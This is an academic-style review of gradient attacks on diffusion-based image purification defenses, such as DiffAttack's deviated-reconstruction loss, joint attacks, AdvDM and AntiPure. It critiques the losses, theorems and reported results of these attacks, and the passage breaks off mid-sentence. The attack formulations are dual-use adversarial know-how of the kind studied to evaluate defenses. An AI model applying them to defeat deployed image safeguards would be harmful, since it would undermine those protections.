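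Kassis and colleagues reject the argument for selection because DiffHammer treats purifications as belonging to fixed groups, vulnerable or not, even though the attacker's input influences every denoising step. They prove that following the averaged gradient of the classification loss shifts the whole distribution of purified images toward misclassified ones, so a purification that resists the current perturbation may fail against a later one. They add that the mismatched step sizes in DiffHammer's code weakened the standard gradient attacks in its comparison. When they re-ran both attacks with corrected gradients and scored them by majority vote, DiffHammer had no meaningful advantage over plain averaging on DiffPure and did clearly worse on GDMP.

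The re-run is more persuasive than the theorem. Wang and colleagues define the vulnerable group by the best perturbation available within the budget, so the group does not change as the attack proceeds. Showing that averaging moves the purifier's outputs in a harmful direction also does not show that it moves them as far as possible. The scoring rule matters too, because neglecting some of the purifications makes an attack less successful under a majority vote but more successful under worst-of-10. The purifications still disagree when the gradients are correct: the plain attack by Kassis and colleagues left DiffPure with much lower robustness under worst-of-10 than under majority vote.

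## The deviated-reconstruction loss on intermediate denoising steps

Kang and colleagues presented DiffAttack at NeurIPS 2023. They thought earlier attacks had failed because of long gradient paths, so they gave the attacker a loss to maximise at many of the denoising steps. Path length was probably not the main obstacle, but a loss on the intermediate states could still help if it gave the attack a larger or steadier gradient in a useful direction.

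### Why the attacker can't simply classify the intermediate images

Kang and colleagues considered the natural choice of loss for partly denoised images, which is to average the classification loss over several of them, but rejected it because the classifier was trained only on clean images and the intermediate ones are noisy. Nie and colleagues make the same point about the noised image in DiffPure, which is why their defense denoises before classifying. The classifier's output and gradient on such an image are poor guides to its output on the purified one.

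An attacker could train a separate classifier for each noise level, but Kang and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for a purifier with many steps. Applying the ordinary classifier to the rough guess $\hat{x}_0$ that the noise prediction gives at any step would take less computation, but they do not discuss this option. That guess contains much less noise, although it is blurry at high noise levels because the network averages over the clean images that could have produced its input. Kang and colleagues instead chose a loss without a classifier.

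### The loss and one iteration of the attack

The purifier produces two series of images from the adversarial input. In the forward process the images $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ become noisier, where $T$ is the last noising step. In the reverse process the images $x'_{T-1}, \dots, x'_0$ become cleaner. If the denoising works well, $x_t$ and $x'_t$ should look like noisy copies of the same picture with the same amount of noise. The deviated-reconstruction loss measures how far apart they are:

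$$L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\alpha(t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(x_t, x'_t)\big]\Big]$$

$d$ is a distance, $\alpha(t)$ is a weight for each step (unrelated to the noise schedule's $\alpha_t$), and the inner average is over the purifier's random noise. In the experiments, Kang and colleagues sampled steps uniformly and weighted them equally, so the loss is a plain average. Maximising the loss pushes the reconstruction away from the images it should match. The formula does not use the correct label.

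The full attack maximises

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{dev}}$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is a classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Kang and colleagues expected the second term to be easier to optimise and to help the first, since a badly reconstructed image is more likely to receive a wrong label. They also warned that a large $\lambda$ would drown out the information about where the classifier's decision boundary lies. They set $\lambda$ to 1. The meaning of that value depends on $d$, and neither their formula nor their list of settings specifies whether $d$ sums or averages over pixels. For a squared distance on a CIFAR-10 image, the two versions differ by a factor of 3,072.

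The attack reuses AutoAttack's version of PGD and runs for 100 iterations, once with cross-entropy as the classification loss and once with AutoAttack's rescaled margin loss. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The attack purifies the current image 20 times and saves the noised and partly denoised images.
2. It computes the classification loss on each purified image and the distances at the sampled steps, and adds them.
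3. It works backward through each purification with checkpointing and averages the 20 gradients.
4. It takes a step that raises the loss, clips the result to the budget, and combines 75% of this move with 25% of the previous one. The step size starts at twice the budget and halves at preset iterations.
5. It keeps the new image if its combined loss is the highest so far.

For a 100-step purifier, one attack run of 100 iterations takes 200,000 network calls per image in the forward passes, and checkpointing repeats all of them during the backward passes.

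The backward pass needs one addition to ordinary checkpointing. Because the loss has terms at many steps, the gradient of each term has to enter the calculation at its own step. If $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to $x'_t$ and $f_r$ is one denoising step, then

$$g_t = \left(\frac{\partial f_r(x'_t)}{\partial x'_t}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-1} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{dev}}}{\partial x'_t}$$

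Kang and colleagues' pseudocode for the backward pass contains only the first term. Code that follows it literally would backpropagate the loss at the final image but miss the losses at the intermediate steps. The forward images $x_t$ also depend on the input, so their gradients have to be added.

AutoAttack normally stops working on an image once the classifier mislabels it, but DiffAttack continues, because a single error may be due to a lucky noise draw. This is sensible against any randomised defense and is unrelated to the purifier loss. The rule in step 5 is more questionable because it selects the final image by the combined loss. An image that the classifier still labels correctly can therefore replace one that it mislabels, if the first image's reconstruction is distorted enough.

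### Which terms have short gradient paths

The argument for the loss depends on some of its terms being only a few denoising network calls away from the input. Adding noise requires no network calls, and the reverse process starts from $x_T$, so $x'_t$ comes after $T-t$ calls. Terms at large $t$ are therefore closest to the input, while the term at $t=0$ is as many calls away as the classification loss.

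Kang and colleagues give two accounts of how the time step affects the gradient problem, and the accounts conflict as written. When they introduce the loss, they state that terms at large $t$ relieve the problem, which agrees with the count. When they later discuss where to place the loss, they state that small time steps avoid the problem and large ones do not. The second account is correct only if "time step" there means the number of denoising steps already completed. That is probably what they meant, since they call the interval from 0 to $T/3$ the initial stage.

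The terms with short paths have a different weakness, which is that the purifier has not done much yet. Suppose for simplicity that the network makes the same guess $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean image at every step. The noising and denoising equations then give

$$x'_t - x_t = w_t\,(\hat{x}_0 - \tilde{x}) + \text{noise}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(1-\bar\alpha_T/\bar\alpha_t\big)}{1-\bar\alpha_T}$$

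where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacker's input. The weight $w_t$ is the share of the purifier's change to the image that has appeared by step $t$. The noise is there because the forward and reverse processes draw their random values separately. The table uses DiffPure's schedule on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Step $t$ | Network calls before $x'_t$ | Weight $w_t$ | Standard deviation of the noise |
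|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

After one denoising step, only 2% of the purifier's change has appeared, and random noise hides most of that. For a squared distance, the average gradient of each term is proportional to $w_t^2$, so the term at $t=99$ contributes less than a thousandth as much as the term at $t=0$. The later denoising steps, which have the long paths, therefore dominate an equally weighted average.

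However, a long path does not make these terms useless, because each one also compares the purifier's work with the input directly. Under the same simplification, the gradient of the squared distance with respect to the input is

$$2\,w_t^2\,(J - I)^{\top}(\hat{x}_0 - \tilde{x})$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the purifier's guess with respect to the input and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $J$ shrinks to zero, the gradient of a classification loss shrinks with it. The gradient of the deviated-reconstruction loss does not, because $-I$ remains. It then points from the purified image toward the input and pushes the input further in that direction. Most of the loss's resistance to vanishing gradients therefore seems to come from this direct comparison and not from its early placement.

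A comparison by Kang and colleagues is consistent with this. They applied the loss to a third of the denoising steps, choosing either the first third, the final third, or the same number of steps spread across the whole process. Spreading the steps out lowered robust accuracy the most. If short paths were the main benefit, applying the loss to the early steps should have worked best. Kang and colleagues attribute the result to a trade-off between usable gradients and supervision of the later steps, and the weights in the table are one reason to expect such a trade-off.

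### The loss on the one-pixel purifier

The purifier for one-pixel images shows what this gradient does to an attack. It returns $D(x)=\tanh(4x)$, and the two natural images have the values −1 and +1. The attacker starts near +1 and wants the output to fall below zero. If the random noise is left out, the deviated-reconstruction loss at the last step and its slope are

$$R(x) = (x - D(x))^2, \qquad R'(x) = 2\,(x-D(x))\,(1-D'(x))$$

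A simple classification loss for this attacker is $-D(x)$, which rises as the output moves toward the wrong class. Where the loss has a negative slope, PGD lowers $x$, as the attacker wants.

| Input $x$ | Purified value | Slope of $-D(x)$ | Slope of $(x-D(x))^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | −2.24 | +1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | −0.026 | −0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.999 | −0.005 | +0.001 |
| 1.2 | 1.000 | −0.001 | +0.40 |

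At 0.8, the deviated-reconstruction loss works as intended. It is about 14 times as steep as the classification loss, and its slope has the right sign. The purifier pushes the pixel back to about 1, so the attacker increases the disagreement by lowering the pixel.

At 1.2, the purifier also returns about 1, but the attacker increases the disagreement by raising the pixel, which moves it away from the decision boundary. The slope is as steep as at 0.8 but has the wrong sign. With $\lambda=1$, it outweighs the classification loss, whose slope is only −0.001. An attack that starts from a random point near the clean image could therefore move toward the boundary or away from it.

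Even an attack that starts on the right side doesn't reach the boundary with this loss alone. The gap between the input and the purified value is greatest at about $x=0.33$, where the purifier returns 0.87. Below that point the purified value falls faster than the input, so the gap shrinks and the loss pushes the pixel back up. The attack therefore stalls at an image that the purifier still assigns to the original class. When $\lambda=1$, the classification loss can move the pixel on to the boundary because its slope is steeper in this region. When $\lambda$ is above about 1.9, the combined loss has a peak before the boundary where the attack can get stuck.

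The sign of the slope at 0.8 also depends on whether the code differentiates through the forward image. If it treated that image as a constant and differentiated only the purified one, the slope would be about +0.01 and the attack would move away from the boundary.

In this example, PGD with the classification loss alone moves in the right direction from every starting point. The extra term can therefore help only where the gradient is so small that noise or numerical error would otherwise determine its sign, and only if the term happens to point the right way. Real images have thousands of dimensions, and most directions that increase the reconstruction error lead neither straight toward the boundary nor straight away from it. The same problem remains, though, because the reconstruction loss does not distinguish distortions that change the class from those that don't.

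### The theorem behind the loss

Kang and colleagues support the loss with a theorem that connects it to errors in the purifier's score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Let $q_t$ be the distribution of the noised adversarial image at step $t$ and $q'_t$ the distribution of the partly denoised one. The theorem uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and can never exceed 1. The theorem states that

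$$D_{TV}(q_t, q'_t) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_\theta - \nabla \log q'_t\rVert^2 + C_1} \;+\; \sqrt{2 - 2\exp(-C_2\lVert\delta\rVert^2)} \;+\; \epsilon_{re}$$

$$C_1 = (L_u + 8M^2)\int_t^T \beta(s)\,ds, \qquad C_2 = \frac{1}{8(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The constants $L_u$ and $\epsilon_{re}$ bound the network's score error and reconstruction error on clean images, and $M$ bounds the length of the true score.

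The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between $q_t$ and $q'_t$, adding bounds on three distances that connect them through the clean image. The first distance, from the noised adversarial image to the noised clean image, is between two Gaussians with a known separation and gives the term with $\delta$. The second, from the noised clean image to its reconstruction, is $\epsilon_{re}$ by assumption. The third is from that reconstruction to the reconstruction of the adversarial image. Kang and colleagues bound it by following how the two distributions drift apart during denoising, which introduces the score error.

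They then infer from the inequality that if the attack makes $q_t$ and $q'_t$ very different, the right side must be large too, so the score error must have grown. This inference is valid only if the other terms on the right are small. Since the left side is at most 1, a perturbation term above 1 would satisfy the inequality even with no score error.

DiffPure's settings let us check the size of that term. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which introduced the diffusion model that DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10, raises the noise rate from 0.1 to 20 over the full process. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives the integral of that rate as $\tfrac12(19.9)t^2 + 0.1t$, which is 0.1095 at DiffPure's stopping time of 0.1. So $\bar\alpha_t = e^{-0.1095} \approx 0.896$ and $C_2 \approx 1.21$.

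A perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 on all 3,072 colour values has a squared length of 3.02 if pixels range from 0 to 1. The perturbation term is then

$$\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-1.21 \times 3.02}} \approx 1.40$$

These diffusion models actually represent pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles the perturbation and quadruples its squared length to 12.1. The term rises to 1.41, almost its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$. It is even closer to that maximum at earlier times because there is less noise. The theorem therefore gives no information about the score error in the setting where Kang and colleagues tested the attack. On the −1 to 1 scale, the term falls below 1 at time 0.1 only for perturbations that change a typical colour value by less than about 1.7 out of 255.

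A tighter inequality would not fix this. The total variation distance between two Gaussians with the same noise has an exact formula, and here the distance is less than a millionth below its maximum of 1. The noised clean image and the noised adversarial image are almost perfectly distinguishable, so a proof that passes from one to the other already has a bound of nearly 1 after its first step.

The score-error term is also too large to be useful. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 gives a score with a typical length of about 170, so $M$ must be at least that large. Over the full denoising, $C_1$ alone then contributes about 80 to the right side. The proof also omits the factor of two needed to split a squared distance into two squares, but correcting this would only loosen the bound.

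The loss also measures the distance between pairs of images, while the total variation distance in the theorem compares distributions, so a large deviated-reconstruction loss does not imply a large total variation distance. Two independent noisings of the same image at step 100 have identical distributions but are about 25 apart in Euclidean distance. The adversarial perturbation shifts the image by only 3.3 but raises the total variation distance from 0 to almost 1.

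Kang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for purifiers that denoise in discrete steps. With the same numbers, its perturbation term is about 0.54, much smaller than in the first theorem, only because their formula multiplies by the noise variance where the first theorem divides by it. Both terms describe the same pair of Gaussians and should be equal, so their formula appears to be wrong.

The attack could still cause score errors, since a network trained on clean images may well give poor estimates on adversarial ones. Kang and colleagues infer from the attack's success that the score is inaccurate in some regions, but they did not measure the error during an attack. A drop in robust accuracy is weak evidence for that explanation, because an attack can also succeed when the score is estimated correctly. If two classes are similar enough after noising, even a perfect denoiser will sometimes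 return an image from the wrong class.

### The results reported in 2023

DiffAttack was much stronger than the attacks Kang and colleagues compared it with. The table gives robust accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "DDPM" is a purifier that uses the discrete denoising steps, and 0.5 is a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

| Purifier and dataset | Budget | Earlier attack | DiffAttack |
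|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 78.58% | 64.06% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.00% | 54.69% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 76.56% | 63.28% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 76.56% | 67.97% |

Larger classifiers didn't help much. With WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 45.31% for DiffPure and from 74.22% to 59.38% for the DDPM purifier. On ImageNet, DiffPure fell from 44.39% to 31.25% with WideResNet-50-2 and from 43.18% to 32.81% with DeiT-S, a vision transformer. DiffPure's 46.88% on CIFAR-10 was also well below the roughly 65% reached by the best adversarially trained classifiers of the same size, which DiffPure had appeared to beat a year before.

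Kang and colleagues also tested attacks that use no gradients, which barely worked. Square Attack left DiffPure at 82.81%, and SPSA, which estimates a gradient from small random changes to the input, left it at 83.37%. The "joint attack", designed for an older kind of purifier, already used information from the purifier. One version gives equal weight to the sign of the classification gradient and the sign of the score, and it left DiffPure at 72.74%. The other replaces the score with the difference between the purified image and the input, and it left DiffPure at 77.83%. In Kang and colleagues' formula, this second update moves the input toward the purified image, while the deviated-reconstruction loss tends to move it away. Both versions were weaker attacks than the ordinary AutoAttack baseline, which left DiffPure at 70.64%.

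These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the purifier loss. Nie and colleagues had published the 70.64% figure for AutoAttack with 20 noise draws and gradients from the adjoint method. They had checked those gradients by making the solver's steps ten times smaller, which hardly changed robust accuracy. But later work, summarised by Li and colleagues, found that the adjoint method was a flawed basis for an attack. DiffAttack replaced it with checkpointing, added the purifier loss, and continued to optimise images that the classifier had already mislabelled. Any of these three changes could lower robust accuracy.

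Other results suggest that the two changes unrelated to the purifier loss were important. In the same year, Lee and Kim reported 46.84% for DiffPure using a better gradient approximation and only a classification loss, nearly matching DiffAttack's 46.88%. Their attack differed in other ways, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it shows that an attacker could reach about the same result without a purifier loss. Liu and colleagues' correction for lucky misclassifications in AutoAttack made a difference of about six points by itself.

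On the DDPM purifier, DiffAttack beat the earlier attack, BPDA, by about 20 points at 8/255. In the DiffHammer experiments, which used no purifier loss, differentiating through the purifier was enough to gain at least that much. The DDPM results are therefore good evidence that exact gradients matter, but little evidence about the deviated-reconstruction loss.

### Diffusion length and the weight of the loss

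Kang and colleagues varied the number of noising steps in the purifier and attacked each version with DiffAttack. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, a purifier with a medium number of steps was the most robust. The last column is robust accuracy divided by accuracy on clean images.

| Steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.88% | 12.46% | 17% |
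| 100 | 68.75% | 24.62% | 36% |
| 150 | 67.79% | 28.13% | 41% |
| 200 | 65.62% | 26.83% | 41% |

(The main ImageNet results list a diffusion length of 0.015, which must be a misprint for DiffPure's 0.15, since the same 28.13% appears here at 150 steps.)

Kang and colleagues attribute the low robustness of short purifiers to their easier gradients, and the decline at 200 steps to the loss of clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy fits the last column, where the surviving share stays the same from 150 to 200 steps. The gradient explanation is less certain because a longer purifier also adds more noise. With the usual schedule, the standard deviation of the noise rises from about 0.17 at 50 steps to 0.46 at 150. More noise hides more of the perturbation and makes the gradient vary more between draws, so robustness could rise for reasons unrelated to the number of network calls. Removing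 the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps would separate the two effects, but the experiment did not include this.

The closest thing to a direct test of the purifier loss is a comparison of three values of $\lambda$ against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 54.69% at $\lambda=0.1$, 46.88% at 1 and 53.12% at 10. At face value, putting more weight on the purifier loss strengthens the attack only up to a point and then weakens it, as we would expect from the one-pixel example.

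These numbers may come from fewer images than reported. Kang and colleagues describe a test set of 512 images and averages over three random seeds, but all three values and all nine of the main DiffAttack results against DiffPure are multiples of 1/64 after rounding. That would be very unlikely for averages over 1,536 outcomes, and it suggests that the tests used only 64 images. If so, the results for the best and worst values of $\lambda$ differ by five images, which is within the range of chance. The drop from 70.64% to 46.88% is large enough to be credible even with so few images.

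The comparison also omits the most informative value, $\lambda=0$, which would keep the new gradients and remove the purifier loss, and none of the other published experiments includes it. The result at $\lambda=0.1$ is not a good substitute because PGD follows the sign of the combined gradient, so a term with a small weight can still determine the direction at every pixel where its gradient is much larger than that of the classification loss. In the one-pixel example at $x=0.8$, the purifier loss still has the steeper slope at $\lambda=0.1$. Kassis and colleagues later ran the attack with and without the purifier loss on the same corrected gradients.

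## Losses on the denoiser's predictions and on the purifier's own objective

Every purifier has some measure of how natural an image is. A diffusion purifier follows the score, which its network learned by minimising the error of its noise predictions. Other purifiers minimise a loss each time they process an image. An attacker who knows the measure can use it in two opposite ways. One is to find an image that fools the classifier but looks natural by this measure, which should pass through the purifier almost unchanged. The other is to make the image look as unnatural as possible by the same measure, so that it should come out damaged. DiffAttack's deviated-reconstruction loss is also based on this second idea. Researchers tried both approaches before diffusion models became the usual purifiers, and neither worked well.

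### Joint attacks on score-based purifiers

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, built a defense called ADP that closely resembles DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise to the image once, takes up to ten steps along the estimated score, and averages the classifier's outputs over ten such runs. They tested it with two "joint attacks", which mix the classifier's gradient with information from the purifier. The score version updates the image by

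$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\big[w\,\mathrm{sign}\,s_\theta(x^{(k)}) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(F(x^{(k)}),y)\big]\Big)$$

and the full version replaces the score with the purifier's total change to the image:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\big[w\,\mathrm{sign}\big(P(x^{(k)})-x^{(k)}\big) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(F(x^{(k)}),y)\big]\Big)$$

The weight $w$ was 0.5 and the step size $\eta$ was 2/255. Yoon and colleagues reasoned that ADP would not purify an image whose score is close to zero, so the attack should look for a misclassified image with a low score.

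On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ADP kept 70.61% robust accuracy under the score version of the joint attack and 78.39% under the full version. Plain BPDA lowered it slightly further, to 69.71%. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern for DiffPure, which kept 72.74% under the score version, 77.83% under the full version, and 70.64% under an attack that used adjoint gradients. On their DDPM purifier, the full version left 76.26% and BPDA left 75.00%. They did not run the score version there because that purifier has no score estimator, although its noise prediction is a score estimate up to a factor.

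Much of the weakness comes from the update rule. With equal weights, the signs of the classifier's gradient and the purifier term add up to a full step at pixels where they agree and cancel where they disagree. The purifier term can therefore cancel a step along the classifier's gradient, but it can never add a step of its own. It cancels many steps the attacker needs, because the score points toward more natural images, and the natural images closest to a slightly altered image of a dog are mostly images of dogs.

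The one-pixel purifier is an extreme case. For Gaussian noise, the score is proportional to the purified value minus the input, so both versions of the attack behave identically. Between 0 and about 1, the purifier raises the pixel and the classifier's gradient lowers it, so the pixel doesn't move. A pixel that starts at 1.2 falls to about 1 and stops there, still in its original class. In a real image, the purifier and the classifier's gradient push in opposite directions at only some pixels, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

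The joint attacks have two further problems. First, they compute the classifier's gradient at the unpurified input, whereas BPDA computes it at the purified image, which is what the classifier receives. Second, the reasoning about low scores fails for purifiers that add noise. The score of a noised image is large because of the noise, whatever the input was, so DiffPure always has a lot to remove.

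Yoon and colleagues also tested ADP without its initial noise, where the reasoning should apply best. Accuracy was still about 81% under the joint attacks, compared with 76.87% under BPDA and 47.6% under the gradient-free attack SPSA. The joint attacks therefore missed images that defeated the purifier.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) later attacked the full ADP defense with an ordinary classification loss and reduced its robust accuracy to 33.7%. They differentiated through the purification steps, averaged the gradient over 200 noise draws, and took only ten attack steps.

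### The auxiliary-aware attack

*Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) proposed SOAP, a purifier with an explicit loss. SOAP trains a classifier together with a second task that needs no labels, such as reconstructing the image, predicting its rotation, or giving the same output for two altered copies. The model tends to do badly on the second task when the image is adversarial, so SOAP runs PGD in reverse, changing the input in five small steps to reduce the loss on that task, and then classifies the result.

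An attacker who knows this can maximise

$$L_{\text{cls}} - \beta L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the loss that SOAP minimises. A positive $\beta$ favours images that already do well on the second task and give the purifier little to correct. A negative $\beta$ attacks both tasks at once.

Shi and colleagues tried both negative and positive values of $\beta$ and found that neither helped the attacker. Robust accuracy rose for all three tasks as $\beta$ became more negative. With a positive $\beta$, it rose for image reconstruction and label consistency and stayed about the same for rotation. They concluded that the added term obscures the cross-entropy gradient, and that knowing the defense gives an attacker no advantage.

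The explanation is plausible, but the conclusion was wrong. Croce and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of SOAP's label-consistency version from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%. They used only a classification loss, averaging its gradients over every intermediate image that SOAP produced. Kang and colleagues rejected a similar idea for diffusion purifiers because a classifier does not work well on noisy images. SOAP adds no noise during purification, so its intermediate images are close to those the classifier handles well.

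Croce and colleagues found the same thing with AID-Purifier, a defense that changes the input until a second network no longer detects an attack. Its developers had tried an attack that combined the classification loss with the detector's output, and it was no stronger than an attack that ignored the purifier. Croce and colleagues used BPDA with a classification loss alone and measured 43.8% robust accuracy, lower than the classifier's 49.3% without the purifier.

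In all three cases, a better classification gradient worked where the purifier term had not. The comparison is not quite a fair test of purifier losses, because the joint and auxiliary-aware attacks did not differentiate through the purification. It does show that a purifier term doesn't make up for a poor gradient.

### Raising the noise-prediction error

A more direct attack maximises the prediction error that the denoiser was trained to minimise. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack, called AdvDM, to protect pictures rather than to fool classifiers. Artists and others add the perturbation to their own pictures before publishing them, so that anyone who later trains or prompts a diffusion model with those pictures gets poor results.

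In this setting, purification serves as an attack instead of a defense. The owner of the picture adds the perturbation, and the person who wants to copy the picture uses a purifier to remove it. The owner wants the output to be spoiled, with odd textures or a face that no longer resembles the person, and no class label is involved. Researchers measure the damage with image-quality scores such as FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and rises as they become less alike.

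AdvDM targets latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models first use an encoder network $\mathcal{E}$ to compress the image into a smaller array, called the latent, and then add and remove noise there. A decoder turns the result back into an image. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, write the loss as

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon \big\rVert^2, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

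The attacker draws a random timestep and random noise, computes the error of one prediction, and takes a PGD step that increases that error. For pixel-space models, such as those in DiffPure and GDMP, the same formula applies with $x$ in place of $\mathcal{E}(x)$.

Each gradient passes through the denoising network only once, because the attacker can jump to any noise level without running the steps before it. An attack of 100 iterations with one draw each takes 100 forward calls, compared with 200,000 for DiffAttack on a 100-step purifier. It also avoids the memory problem and possible vanishing gradients of backpropagating through a long chain.

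In the pixel version, this loss is closely related to the deviated-reconstruction loss. If $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's one-step guess at the clean image, the noising equation gives

$$\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon \big\rVert^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big\lVert \hat{x}_0 - x \big\rVert^2$$

The attack therefore pushes the one-step guess away from the input, with a weight that depends on the noise level. On DiffPure's schedule, the weight is about 9 at step 100 and about 500 at step 10. As with the deviated-reconstruction loss, a large error may not change the class.

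### Choosing the most vulnerable step

AdvDM draws its steps at random. In *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether some steps are better targets than others. They perturbed the input images of image-conditioned diffusion models, which do tasks such as filling in a missing region or sharpening a blurry image.

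They also used a mean fluctuation attack, which maximises the size of the average of the predicted noise, whether or not this increases the prediction error. They chose this loss because they had noticed that a diffusion model is very sensitive to the average of its noise. Shifting the average of the starting noise by 10% was enough to produce a blank image.

Their estimate of how much an attacker gains by targeting step $t$ out of $T$ is, in the notation used here,

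$$v(t) \;\propto\; \Big(1-\frac{0.8\,t}{T}\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i(1-\bar\alpha_i)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2.08+9.2\,|t-i|/T\big)}$$

The factor in front reflects Yu and colleagues' finding that predictions are harder to disturb when the image contains more noise. Inside the sum, the fraction with $\beta_i$ measures how strongly an error at step $i$ affects the final image. Errors at noisy steps matter more because later denoising amplifies them. The last fraction measures how well a perturbation made for step $t$ works at step $i$, which depends on how close the steps are. Yu and colleagues fitted the numerical constants to measurements on one inpainting model.

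The best target is a compromise between steps that are easy to disturb and steps where a disturbance matters. On three models, the attack was strongest near $t = 0.8T$. In the image-filling test with the largest masks, at 8/255 and 70 iterations, FID rose as follows:

| Attack | Steps drawn at random | Most vulnerable step only |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 18.4 | 22.9 |
| Mean fluctuation | 33.4 | 52.5 |

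FID was 10.6 without an attack. Choosing the step helped both losses, but AdvDM improved more from changing the loss than from changing the step. With 1,000 iterations, drawing steps in proportion to their estimated vulnerability worked better (FID 63.4) than always using the most vulnerable one (FID 59.2).

The method doesn't transfer easily to purifiers. A step near $0.8T$ is around step 800 of 1,000, but DiffPure uses only the first 100 to 150. If we apply the formula to only the first 100 steps, their estimated vulnerabilities differ by about a tenth, so choosing among these steps gains little. The models that Yu and colleagues attacked also receive the perturbed image again at every step, whereas DiffPure receives it only once, with noise added. GDMP is a closer match because its guidance compares each denoising step with the input, but the experiments did not include it.

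### AntiPure

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) targeted the purifier in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. They did so because someone who wants to train Stable Diffusion on a stranger's photos can purify them first, which removes most of the effect of AdvDM and similar methods.

Yang and colleagues rejected the obvious solution, an end-to-end attack that spoils the training of the image generator after purification, because the gradient would have to pass through both the purifier and Stable Diffusion. In their test, tracking just five denoising steps took up to 25 GB of memory for a 2 GB purifier. Checkpointing would have reduced the memory but not the computing time.

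They then considered attacking the purifier separately, either by minimising or by maximising the same distance:

$$\min_\delta \lVert P(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\delta \lVert P(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert$$

Minimising this loss would make the purifier leave the perturbed photo unchanged, so an AdvDM-style perturbation could survive. The attacker would then have to satisfy two objectives at once. Yang and colleagues also argued that a purifier's output is too random to preserve such fine detail. They purified a clean photo and a perturbed one 100 times each at two noise levels, and the outputs varied far more than the two inputs differed from each other.

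That experiment does not settle the matter, because they made the perturbed photo by raising the noise-prediction error, not by trying to keep the purifier from changing it. End-to-end attacks on classifiers also show that adversarial changes can survive purification in many noise draws. Still, the argument led them to choose to maximise the distance, which they call anti-purification. In practice, they maximised the pixel model's noise-prediction error instead.

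#### Why the purifier is a hard target

Yang and colleagues found that raising this error alone did not distort the overall structure of an image, and they give three reasons.

Attacks on Stable Diffusion can exploit its vulnerable encoder, but a pixel-space purifier consists only of the denoising network. When Yang and colleagues bypassed the encoder by perturbing Stable Diffusion's latents directly, the attack became much less effective. They also attacked a pixel-space model on 200 images and compared the outputs of its internal blocks for clean and perturbed inputs. The differences were small in the first half of the network, grew in the second half, and mostly disappeared before the final output. They suspect that connections from the early layers to the late ones cancel the disturbance.

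**The purifier's weights do not change.** A protective perturbation normally acts like poisoned training data because the copier trains the generator on the perturbed photos. Nobody trains the purifier on those photos, so they cannot corrupt what it has learned about natural images.

The purifier runs only the steps with little noise. A diffusion model settles an image's overall layout while the noise is still high and fills in the texture later. Purification starts from a lightly noised photo whose layout is already visible, so the attacker can change mainly the texture.

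#### The two guidance terms

Given these limits, AntiPure aims at texture. It adds two terms to the noise-prediction error.

The frequency term acts on the one-step guess $\hat{x}_0$. It divides this image into small square patches and applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses each patch as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It then averages the coefficients of the finest quarter:

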